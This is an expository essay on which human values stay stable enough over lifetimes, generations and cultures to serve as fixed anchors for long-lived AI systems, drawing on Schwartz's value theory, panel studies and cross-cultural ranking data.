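# Which Human Values Are Stable Enough to Anchor Long-Term AI Alignment

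## What it means for a value to be stable, and for an AI to be anchored to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with what people want, need or value. Developers usually align a system with the wants and values people have when it is trained. That is a weak basis for a system meant to serve people for decades, because views that nearly everyone holds at one time may look mistaken or cruel a few decades later. One proposal is to find the values that change very little and build the system around them. Judging this proposal requires careful definitions, because people use both "value" and "stable" to mean several different things.

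Suppose engineers in 1950 had built an assistant to serve the same American families for a hundred years. They trained it on the newspapers, sermons, advice columns and medical books of the day, and it picked up the views that good children obey, that parents should not divorce, and that homosexuality is a sickness and a danger. The engineers could have cited their government on the last point. *These People Are Frightened to Death* (Adkins, 2016) recounts that the U.S. Senate's *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government*, published in December 1950, concluded that homosexuals were "unsuitable for employment in the Federal Government". In 2026 the assistant would still have twenty-four years to run, and a great-grandchild of its first owners might be asking it for help with her wedding to another woman. Which values should the engineers have fixed in 1950, and which should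 they have left open to change?

Researchers have since built language models of roughly this kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on English text from before 1931 and warns users that the model "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on". *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text stops at a chosen year, and finds that such models reproduce a period's moral judgements more reliably than models that are only told to imitate it.

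### Values, and what people confuse with them

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. His theory, the one psychologists use most, names ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). People everywhere recognise all ten but rank them differently.

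Values are more general than norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations (Schwartz, 2022). A norm is a society's shared judgement about whether a kind of act is acceptable. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) describes an attitude as one person's judgement of a specific object, such as divorce. A preference is narrower still, a ranking of particular options that may or may not express a value.

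A need does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Small children, for example, often do not want the food they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the philosopher David Wiggins's account, in which a person's needs, in the sense that matters morally, are what the person must have to avoid harm. What counts as a need is open to dispute, since many people now include refrigeration and internet access and their grandparents did not. One reply is that a refrigerator is only a new way to meet the old need for safe food.

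Within one person's life, attitudes, preferences and social norms can change while the underlying values and needs stay the same. Ruth, a hypothetical mother in one of the assistant's first households, cares above all about her children's welfare in 1950. She disapproves of divorce, as do the people around her, and prefers to stay with a husband she quarrels with. By 1975 the norm has loosened, her attitude has softened, and she prefers to leave. Her children's welfare may matter to her as much as before, but she now believes a quieter house is better for them. Their need for food, safety and care has not changed.

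Conversely, a norm can outlive the value behind it. Schwartz notes that people may cooperate out of benevolence, because they care about others' welfare, or out of conformity, because they want to avoid trouble. A family could therefore keep teaching its children to help at home for seventy-five years while its reason changed from obedience to kindness. An assistant that recorded only the rule would miss the change.

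Someone can value conformity just as much as before and still have reason to act in the opposite way, because norms have changed. In Schwartz's account, people conform by meeting the current expectations of those around them, which may change, whereas they follow tradition by meeting expectations set in the past. A man who valued conformity in 1950 had a motive to shun a gay neighbour. If he values it just as much today, in a town where shunning a gay neighbour is considered rude, he has a motive to be civil.

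Values are still related to attitudes. Schwartz reports data from more than 35,000 respondents to the 2002–3 European Social Survey, who said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to tradition and conformity tended to agree less, and people who gave more weight to universalism and hedonism tended to agree more. Over time, values also seem to influence attitudes more than attitudes influence values. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that both change gradually and that the effects in both directions were small, but larger from values to later attitudes.

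### Senses of "stable"

When psychologists call a person's values stable, they may be referring to any of three measurements. The invented scores below show how far two of these measurements can diverge. Three people rate the importance of conformity from 1 to 6, in 1950 and again in 1975.

| Person | 1950 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 5 |
| Frank | 5 | 3 |
| Doris | 4 | 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 3 |

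Ruth ranks first, Frank second and Doris third at both dates. Rank-order stability, the extent to which people keep their position relative to one another, is therefore perfect, with a rank correlation of 1. But the mean fell by two points, a large mean-level change on a six-point scale. If the only change had been Ruth and Doris swapping their 1950 scores, the mean would have stayed at 5 and the rank order would have reversed.

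Profile stability concerns the order of one person's values. If Doris put conformity above hedonism in 1950 and below it in 1975, her profile changed, even though she ranked last of the three people on conformity both times.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, computed all three for 1,599 Dutch people between 2008 and 2020. For profile stability, they correlated each person's ranking of nine values at the start with the same person's ranking at the end. For rank-order stability, they correlated the whole group's scores on each value at the two dates. For mean-level change, they fitted growth curves through seven rounds of the survey. Rank-order stability can be high even when everyone's scores have changed, so designers of a long-lived assistant for a whole population should look at the means. Designers of an assistant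 for Ruth alone would care most about her profile.

Stability across cultures is a separate matter, and it too can mean several things. People in different societies might recognise the same values, have values that conflict in the same pattern, or rank the values in the same order. Schwartz cites samples from 67 nations as evidence for the shared pattern of conflict. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, argue for a good deal of agreement about the ranking, but also find that groups vary substantially around the common baseline. Such agreement doesn't establish stability over time, because societies that rank values alike this year could all have ranked them differently in 1800.

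Stability within persons does not guarantee stability across history, either. Schwartz describes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards, with those who grew up in insecurity giving more weight to material safety for the rest of their lives. If Inglehart is right, a society's values can change completely while hardly anyone changes their mind, because the old die and the young replace them. Conversely, if every generation grew more attached to tradition with age in the same way, individuals would change but the society would not. Evidence about people's values quickly becomes scarcer further back in time. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon, who devised one of the first questionnaires on personal values, published their theory in 1931, so for anything earlier researchers have to work from texts, laws and customs.

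The remaining sense is stability under reflection, which a value has if the person who holds it would keep it after examining it with good information and considering objections. Everyday persistence is poor evidence of this. Steinert reports a suggestion by the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson that values resemble truisms, which people rarely question. Steinert also describes a method devised by Milton Rokeach, an earlier theorist of values, that shows people mismatches between their values, their behaviour and what they expect of themselves. The mismatch troubles them, and some change their values to remove it. They do so under pressure for consistency, and whether the change is also an improvement depends on which side of the mismatch they changed.

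### What an AI system could be aligned with

An AI system's alignment target is whatever the system is meant to act in line with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as possible targets. An assistant built in 1950 would have behaved quite differently depending on which of these it was aligned to.

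An assistant aligned with instructions does what its user literally says. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. An assistant aligned with intentions avoids this problem by working out what the user means, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. If a father asks for help making his son behave and intends to beat him, understanding that intention doesn't make the assistant's help any less harmful.

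Revealed preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows, so they can be observed. But many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them or want to control how others live. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a person with few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone raised in comfort. If Ruth never looks for paid work because no one around her thinks a mother should have any, an assistant that learns from her behaviour will conclude that she does not want a job. Gabriel's fourth candidate is informed preferences, which are what Ruth would want if she were rational and had the facts. Using these would correct many errors but not cruelty, because, as David Hume held, a person can be fully informed, reason well about means and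 still have any end.

An assistant aligned with its users' interests would pursue what is objectively good for them, including health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about most moral questions. But interests alone do not settle how to trade one person's good against another's, or whose good counts, and a society guided only by interests could punish an innocent person if that kept the peace.

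Gabriel's remaining option is to align AI with values, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. This target can combine the others, for instance by following a user's wishes within limits that protect everyone's interests. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition is too vague to put into practice, and proposes to treat values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely means to something else. Developers can ask users about these criteria. But neither definition would have prevented the 1950 assistant's moral errors if American society had defined what it ought to do. Gabriel recognizes this problem and looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

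In practice, developers have relied mostly on preferences. In the common method of training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers and choose the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those chosen. Increasingly, another AI model does the comparing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cautions that the preferences behind such training may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by limited options). *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and likewise found definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow".

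The people or models that judge an AI's answers also tie it to their own period. Levine and his co-authors wanted their model free of modern influence, but they used a current AI model to rate its answers, and after that training an earlier, smaller version wrote in the list-heavy style of a web article. The 1950 assistant would likewise have had raters from 1950. *ProgressGym* (2024), a framework for training and testing models on eight centuries of historical text, criticizes alignment methods in general for neglecting time. It warns of value lock-in, in which one set of values persists because people have lost the means of revising it.

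### What an anchor has to do

An anchor is a part of the alignment target that designers hold fixed, or make very hard to change, while they revise the rest. A good anchor has to persist among the people the system serves for as long as the system runs. It also has to be specific enough to guide action and worth keeping.

The first two requirements are in tension. Care for one's children probably mattered to American parents in 1950 about as much as it does now. But many parents then took it to mean teaching obedience, and surveys since have shown parents putting more weight on independence. An assistant anchored only to care could not have given definite advice about a fifteen-year-old who refuses to go to church. Steinert similarly points out that two people can both endorse loyalty or honesty and disagree about what it requires. The rule that a child must obey its father is specific enough,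 but it has not lasted. "Children must not go hungry" meets both requirements well, but it covers very little of what a family would ask an assistant about.

A value could pass both of these tests and still be bad. Gabriel relies on the distinction between facts and values. People could be mistaken in what they do and believe, so studying what they do and believe cannot by itself establish what an AI system ought to do. The same is true of studying how long they have believed it. Prejudice can also last, as it did in the campaign against gay federal employees, which Adkins notes went on far longer than the better-known hunt for Communists and damaged many more lives.

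Anchoring an AI to a respectable value such as tradition could also have anchored it to prejudice against gay people. Tradition is one of the ten values that Schwartz finds recognised everywhere, and in the European data, people who ranked it highly were less willing to let gay people live as they wish. Schwartz traces the ten values to the needs of individuals, the demands of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. These origins may well explain why the values endure, but they do not justify every use of them, because a custom can hold a group together at the expense of some of its members.

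Persistence still matters to some extent. A system that holds to values its users have abandoned will work against those users, whether or not the values are good. And a value that has lasted through prosperity, hardship and open criticism has been tested in ways that an unexamined one has not. The view of homosexuality that the engineers of 1950 would have built into their assistant was already old, but few people who held it had ever had to defend it to someone it harmed.

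## How much a person's values change over a lifetime

An assistant that serves someone from their thirties to their eighties could learn their values at the start and keep to them, if those values do not change much. The longest studies of adults' values cover 18 to 26 years, about half that time at most. In these studies, values changed slowly, mostly before the age of forty, and researchers disagree about whether to call adult values stable. The question is hard to settle partly because a different answer on a questionnaire may reflect carelessness rather than a change in values.

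### The circle of values

Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values express similar motives, so one action often serves both, while values on opposite sides tend to motivate opposite actions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism sits between stimulation and achievement.

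Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, give the example of an employee whose boss tells her to do something she objects to. Complying satisfies conformity and security but conflicts with self-direction, while refusing does the opposite. If she values both obedience and freedom highly, she will feel torn whenever she gets such a request. The psychologists reasoned that people would adjust their values to escape these conflicts, so that when one value rose, its opposites would fall.

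They tested this on 811 school students in and around Germany over nine months, on two sets of British university students, one over three months and the other over a year, and on a group of adults. For each person they subtracted the earlier scores from the later ones, then looked at which values changed together. In all four groups the pattern resembled the circle. When a value gained importance, its neighbours tended to gain a little and its opposites tended to lose. The fit was imperfect. For example, among the students followed for three months, those who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less, although the two are neighbours.

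This result is partly arithmetic. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of that person's scores. A gain for one value then requires a loss elsewhere. But the arithmetic does not determine which values decline, and the declines were mostly on the opposite side of the circle, as the theory predicts. If Ruth comes to care more about security after a burglary, her assistant should also expect her to care less about novelty and independence.

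### Twelve years in the Netherlands

Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. The average rank-order correlation of their values between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, was .53. Over the full 12 years it was .44. Self-direction was the most stable value, at .48, and power the least, at .38. This range is narrow, which makes it a poor basis for choosing one value over another as an anchor. The survey also measured power with a single item, "social recognition", and did not measure tradition.

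People's own rankings of their values were more stable. For the typical person, the ranking of the nine values in 2020 correlated .70 with the ranking in 2008, although the correlation was below .47 for a quarter of the sample, and a few people had almost reversed their order. These figures overstate how stable an individual's distinctive priorities are, because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings will look somewhat alike. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) reported a stability of .66 for the overall value profiles of 465 students, but .45 for what was distinctive in each profile. Part of the Dutch .70 is therefore probably the stability of an ordering that most people share. That shared ordering is useful for an assistant meant for everyone, but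 less so for one meant to know a particular person.

Most of the change in the Dutch study was among Millennials, who were 16 to 28 when it began. Their rank-order correlation over the 12 years averaged .34, compared with .47 for Baby Boomers, and was only .25 for benevolence. Millennials' average scores for security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence rose, while those for stimulation and power fell. Based on the growth model, the estimated drop in stimulation for a young woman without a degree was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The oldest generation hardly changed, and no generation's average changed for hedonism, achievement or conformity.

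The sample may make adults' values look more stable than they are. The researchers kept only people who answered in all seven waves, about a quarter of those who answered in 2008. People who fill in the same survey for 12 years may lead more settled lives than those who drop out.

### How much of the change is noise

The correlation between people's reported values at two points in time is .53 after a year or two and still .44 after 12 years, so most of the drop from 1 happens early. One would expect this pattern if much of the drop came from misread questions, passing moods and people choosing a 5 one year and a 6 the next. If the .53 reflected only real change, and people kept changing at the same rate from wherever they had got to, the correlations for the six gaps between waves would multiply, and the 12-year correlation would be about .02.

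Psychologists have a standard correction for such noise. It uses a scale's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability at the first date × reliability at the second date)

If the reliability is .70 at both dates, the 12-year correlation becomes .44 ÷ .70, or about .63, and the correlation between neighbouring waves becomes about .76. Assuming .70 is reasonable for the Dutch panel, where the scales with more than one item had reliabilities between .62 and .78. But those reliabilities only measure how consistently people answered the items on a scale on a single occasion. Researchers can also estimate noise by asking people the same questions again before their values have had time to change. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek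 and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier research with an average correlation of .75 over six weeks, and Bardi and colleagues cite figures of around .90 over a month. If the Dutch questionnaire were that reliable, the corrected 12-year correlation would be only .59 using the six-week figure, or .49 using the one-month figure.

Even the higher estimate, a correlation of .63, leaves room for a good deal of change. If scores follow a bell curve, it means that about 72 of every 100 people in the top half on a value in 2008 were still there in 2020, compared with 50 by chance. An assistant that learned its user's values once and never checked them again would be wrong about a fair number of people within 12 years, though far less often than one that treated every new answer as a change in values.

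### Where the long studies disagree

The other studies covered different people and different questions. Vecchione and colleagues surveyed their students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) is based on three surveys of young Italian adults over eight years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) uses two German panels. One followed mostly highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years. The other followed the general population for 26 years, though only about a fifth of its members supplied data for the whole period.

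| Study | People | Gap between measurements | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues (2026) | 465 students aged 15–18 | 3 years | .30 to .56 |
| Vecchione and colleagues (2016) | 270 Italians aged 20–28 | 4 years | averages of .69 and .77 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, activists | 242 Germans, from about 28 to 46 | 3½ years | .48 to .69 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, general population | 7,833 Germans, from about 21 to 45 | 2 to 9 years | .32 to .72 |
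| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people aged 16–84 at the start | 12 years | .38 to .48 |

The correlations are not directly comparable, because the questionnaires differed and cruder questionnaires produce lower correlations. Still, the teenagers' values appeared less stable than the young adults', and the Italians' values became more stable as they got older. Self-direction was the most stable value in the Dutch sample as a whole, but one of the least stable among the Dutch Millennials. Among the teenagers, acting independently was the least stable of 19 narrower values. People may take longer to settle how much independence they want than how far they will follow rules.

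In both German panels, conservation and self-transcendence became more important with age, while self-enhancement became less important. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* describes a similar drift away from materialism and self-interest over three years, with a rank order nearly as stable as that of personality traits. But the large German survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's values, and its conservation items were about the importance of a happy partnership and children. A rise in that score between 21 and 45 may only mean that people had started families. The activists' questionnaire covered social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and their average score also rose by about half a point on a nine-point scale. This makes the rise in conservation more credible, at least among this unusual group of Germans.

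Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that adult values are not stable and keep developing, though more slowly than in youth. They note that around 45 percent of the variation in the activists' scores came from differences between one person's answers at different times, but that share includes noise. Steady individual trends accounted for only about 3 to 5 percent of the variation among the activists and 5 to 10 percent in the general population. When Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed 10,860 members of the Dutch panel, about half of the variation was again within persons, and individual trends explained only 1 to 2 percent. Adults' answers therefore vary a great deal while their values drift a little, and the two sides disagree more about what to call this pattern than about the numbers.

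Researchers also disagree about why old and young people hold different values. Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the differences to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu, using the same panel, attribute most of them to age. Statistics cannot fully settle this, because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. If a Dutch woman of 65 cares more about universalism than her granddaughter, she may have come to value it as she aged, or she may have learned it growing up in an earlier period. This matters considerably for a long-lived assistant, because the granddaughter will probably come to share her grandmother's values if age is the cause, but will not if generation is. In the first case, the assistant could prepare for the change.

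### Settled dispositions or active updating

Sociologists have also asked whether changes last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person answers the same question year after year. In the active updating model, people revise their previous answer in light of what they have since learned or experienced, and the changes persist. In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed baseline, formed early in life, and their answers depart from it only temporarily.

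Three rounds of a survey are enough to tell the models apart. Suppose a man agrees in 2006 that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as any other mother, and disagrees in 2008. If he has changed his mind, the 2008 answer is the best guide to what he will say in 2010, and the 2006 answer adds nothing. If he was wavering around a settled view, the two answers are equally informative, and the best prediction is based on their average. Kiley and Vaisey put this into one equation:

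predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers together predict the third. The test depends on φ, the weight given to the more recent of those earlier answers. A φ of .5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ close to 1 fits active updating.

They estimated φ for 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using answers from people interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. About 40 percent of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most of the others showed little. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), the same sociologists fitted the two models to all three answers at once, separately for each of the survey's three panels. The settled dispositions model fit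 better in 71 percent of the 536 comparisons and the active updating model in 16 percent, with the rest undecided. The updating model fit better in every panel for only three questions, on whether people read a newspaper, went to bars and kept a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

These questions mostly concern attitudes and behaviour, not values in Schwartz's sense. If people's attitudes are this settled, the values behind them are probably at least as settled, but that is an inference. The original test can also miss change. Measurement error pushes φ towards .5, which biases the test towards settled dispositions. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the shift appears in the constant, not in φ. And four years is a short time for detecting change in a person.

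Lasting change was more common among younger adults than older ones. It was also more common in public behaviour, such as attending church or belonging to a party, where other people's expectations help hold a new habit in place. Kiley and Vaisey expected people of all ages to change their views on gay rights, because leaders in both parties were changing their positions during those years, and there was lasting change in the answers to some of the questions about it. The engineers of 1950 might have correctly found that most adults' views were settled, and then built in as permanent one of the few views that adults would later revise.

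Lersch replied with longer surveys. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) fits a separate trend line to each person's answers and finds lasting change throughout adult life. The data favoured this model for 297 of the 428 questions tested and a model of settled dispositions for 112. The change is small compared with the stable differences between people. It averages about .07 standard deviations in ten years, which is too little to notice in someone you know.

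*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a later study by Edelmann, Kiley, Vaisey and colleagues, measures how much people change instead of comparing models of change. It covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. The study set aside random variation in people's answers and divided the rest into stable differences between people and steady change within them. Change within people made up 9 percent of this remaining variation for the median question and no more than 26 percent for any question. It was greatest on subjects where circumstances change, such as confidence in particular leaders or a person's own finances, and smallest for religious identity, civil liberties and views on gender roles. The stable part includes the effects of anything people went through before the survey began, so a woman who rethought her views at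 forty and joined the panel at fifty would count as stable.

If experience changes adults, large events should change them most. Bardi and colleagues found that people who had been through more life-changing events had changed their values more, and that age made little difference once those events were taken into account. But *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) tracked 40 measures of political belief in Germany, Switzerland and Britain through marriage, first children, the end of a marriage, first jobs, unemployment and retirement, and found no substantive effect. Both results can be true, because Keskintürk studied political beliefs rather than values and estimated average effects, which would be near zero if parenthood made some people more conservative and others less so. After a divorce, Ruth's assistant should probably check whether its picture of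 her is still accurate, without assuming that it knows how she has changed.

### How a society can change when its members do not

When people's values are settled, a society's values can change mainly through generational replacement. Hedonism in the Netherlands is an example. The Dutch panel measured it as the importance of pleasure and a comfortable life. In 2008 it ranked fifth of the nine values among the oldest generation and first among the youngest. Leijen and colleagues found no change in any generation's average over the next 12 years. If that continues, the country will become more hedonistic as its oldest citizens die, even though hardly anyone will have become more hedonistic. Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most other value differences to age, but they also find that older generations value hedonism less.

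An assistant could therefore stay right about the values of each of its first users for life and still become wrong about the household's, because Ruth's granddaughter does not start with the same values Ruth did. Evidence that adults keep their values supports a fairly steady target for one person, but not for people who are not yet born.

Replacement is slow, though, and it cannot account for every change. Kiley and Vaisey recall that in 1972 more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and that three decades later the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Roughly half of an adult population is replaced in thirty years. If none of the new adults had supported the ban and nobody still alive had changed their mind, support would still have been about 20 percent, or somewhat less if those who died had favoured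 it most. Many people who had supported the ban as adults must therefore have stopped supporting it.

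## Which values cultures rank in the same order

Most of the long studies of people's values come from Europe and the United States. Developers who sell an AI assistant in Singapore, Ghana or Brazil also need to know whether people there have the same priorities. On average, people in most countries rank Schwartz's ten values in a similar order, with benevolence at or near the top and power at the bottom. They agree less about what each value requires, and the shared order helps little when two values near the top conflict.

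Cultures can agree or disagree on which values tend to conflict (their structure), how values rank, and which acts they call for (their meaning). Agreement on structure has the broadest support. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, combined ten surveys from 104 countries and found that people who care more about openness to change tend to care less about conservation, as Schwartz's circular model of values predicts. The pattern is less clear in some places. In six samples from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, Schwartz and Bardi could not tell several of the model's ten values apart, and Strack and Dobewall discuss earlier evidence that the model fits somewhat less well in less developed societies. Where the structure holds, an assistant can predict which value conflicts its users will face, but not which value they will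 favor.

### The common order

Schwartz and Bardi compared rankings using surveys that researchers in 63 nations ran between 1988 and 1998. Thirteen samples were representative of a national or local population, or nearly so. The rest were schoolteachers from 56 nations and college students from 54. Everyone rated specific values, such as honesty, wealth and obedience, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi averaged these ratings into scores for the ten broader values, then shifted each sample's scores to a common mean of about 4, because people in some countries rate everything higher.

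| Value | 13 national samples | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations | Singapore teachers | American students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.70 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 | 3.97 | 4.37 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 | 4.71 | 3.86 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 | 4.56 | 4.18 |
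| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 3.60 | 4.54 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 | 2.91 | 4.52 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 | 3.58 | 2.87 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 | 2.47 | 2.67 |

In all three sets of samples, benevolence, self-direction and universalism had the highest averages, and stimulation, tradition and power had the lowest. To see how closely each nation followed this order, Schwartz and Bardi correlated its ten scores with the average scores of all the other nations in the set:

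r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the nation's score for a value, y is the other nations' average score for it, and x̄ and ȳ are the means of the ten x scores and the ten y scores. A value raises the correlation if x and y are both above their means or both below them. For the Singapore teachers and the teacher average in the table, the numerator is 5.11 and the two sums in the denominator are 6.06 and 5.44, which gives a correlation of .89. Power alone contributes about a third of the 5.11, because both of its scores are so low.

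The median correlation was about .9 in each of the three sets, and 83 percent of all the samples correlated at least .80 with the common order. But a correlation this high leaves room for large differences. The American students correlated .89 with the student average, although they put achievement second and universalism seventh. The Singapore teachers put security first, and the two groups' scores correlate only .47 with each other, partly because one group is teachers and the other is students. Without power and tradition, the American students' correlation with the student average drops from .89 to .55, so much of the agreement is about which values matter least.

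### Why most societies might share it

Schwartz and Bardi explain the order by what a society needs from its members. Above all, people in families and other close groups have to cooperate. Benevolence motivates them to do so even when nobody would punish them for refusing, so parents teach it early and often. The pursuit of power, by contrast, often harms others. A society also needs people who work hard and solve new problems, and self-direction encourages this without setting them against one another. People who could never satisfy their own desires would stop contributing, so societies tolerate hedonism and stimulation but rarely teach them. Universalism helps people get along with strangers at school or at work, but it can weaken a group's solidarity in a conflict, which may be why it ranks below benevolence.

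Schwartz and Bardi call this account tentative, and they devised it to fit an order they already knew. If security had ranked first, one could have argued just as easily that a group must survive before it can cooperate. Psychologists who hold that everyone needs close relationships and autonomy would also expect benevolence and self-direction to rank highly.

The exceptions to this shared order include every black African sample, in which people rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The African samples resembled one another (average correlations of .92 for teachers and .94 for students) much more than they resembled the rest of the world (.80 and .73). Schwartz and Bardi suggest that this is because these people grew up in large households, averaging more than ten members. In a crowded home with several generations,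 obedience reduces conflict, and children have little privacy in which to develop a will of their own.

This explanation also came after the results, but researchers could test it by checking whether conformity loses importance as households shrink. If it is right, the common order depends partly on how people live, and engineers could not assume that people will keep the same priorities through another large change in family life. Schwartz and Bardi claim this order only for societies that are at least minimally industrialised.

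### Flattering answers, educated samples and misleading averages

The order might instead reflect the values people think they ought to have. *On being better than average in values* (Elster, Bardi and colleagues, 2026) asked 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia to rate their own values and those of most other people. On a six-point scale, the Americans rated benevolence 5.06 for themselves and 4.54 for others, and power 2.99 for themselves and 4.07 for others. Unless the Americans sampled really did value benevolence more and power less than most people, they rated either themselves too favorably or others too unfavorably.

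Schwartz and Bardi reply that in Finland and Israel, people who tend to present themselves favourably did not rate values as more important than other people did, and that in about twenty countries people's ratings were related to behaviour such as voting and cooperation. But these tests compare people with one another, so if everyone overrated benevolence by half a point, the results would be the same and the average would be too high. The common order is therefore better evidence of what people approve of than of what they will do.

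Teachers and students have more schooling than most people, but this is less of a worry in the countries with broader samples. The teachers' average scores correlated .98 with those of the 13 national samples, and the students' correlated .97. None of the 13 covered a black African population, so the evidence is thinnest for the populations whose order seems to differ most. The South African sample consisted of employed white people in Midrand.

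Averages can also hide disagreement. If half of a country put security first and self-direction last, and the other half did the reverse, the national average would put both values in the middle, where nobody ranked them. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object to comparing countries by their means for this reason. They calculate that if people's values followed Schwartz's circle exactly, the ranking of someone who puts security first would correlate −.93 with that of someone who puts self-direction first. They propose matching each person to the closest of ten such ideal rankings, then comparing how common each type is in each country.

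### Differences within countries and between them

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, tested how far people within a country share values that people elsewhere do not. They used three datasets, each from a different questionnaire, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries. People everywhere largely agreed that values to do with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important. This partly answers the objection about averages, at least for the values near the top. Only conformity varied as it would if each country had its own shared values.

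A person's country reveals little about that person's values. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which country accounted for 2 to 12 percent of the differences between individuals. With a reliability of .70, correcting for measurement noise would raise that range to about 3 to 17 percent, which still leaves most of the variation within countries.

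Another measure is how far two countries' answers overlap. If both sets of answers follow bell curves of the same width, the share of the area under the curves that they have in common is

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d ÷ 2)

where d is the gap between the two means in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. A gap of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium-sized, still leaves an overlap of 80 percent. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 measures, including the ten values, trust and moral attitudes. The average overlap between two countries was 84 percent, compared with about 96 percent between income groups and 97 percent between men and women.

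An overlap of 84 percent corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between two countries. If one person were picked at random from each, the person from the higher-scoring country would score higher about 61 times in 100. Nationality is therefore too weak a basis for guessing a user's values. Some gaps were much larger than the average, mostly on moral judgements about specific conduct. Answers from Pakistan and the Netherlands on whether acts such as abortion and homosexuality can be justified overlapped by only 6 percent.

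More recent surveys mostly reproduce the common order, with variation near the top. Elster and colleagues' average scores correlate with those from Schwartz and Bardi's 13 national samples at .86 and .90 for two American groups, .91 for the Chinese, .79 for the Malaysians and .92 for a group of Israeli students. Every group ranked power last, but the Chinese and the Malaysians ranked security first. *Values as motivating factors for representatives of generation Z* (2024) reports that young Czechs and Slovaks ranked benevolence and universalism highest and conformity and power lowest.

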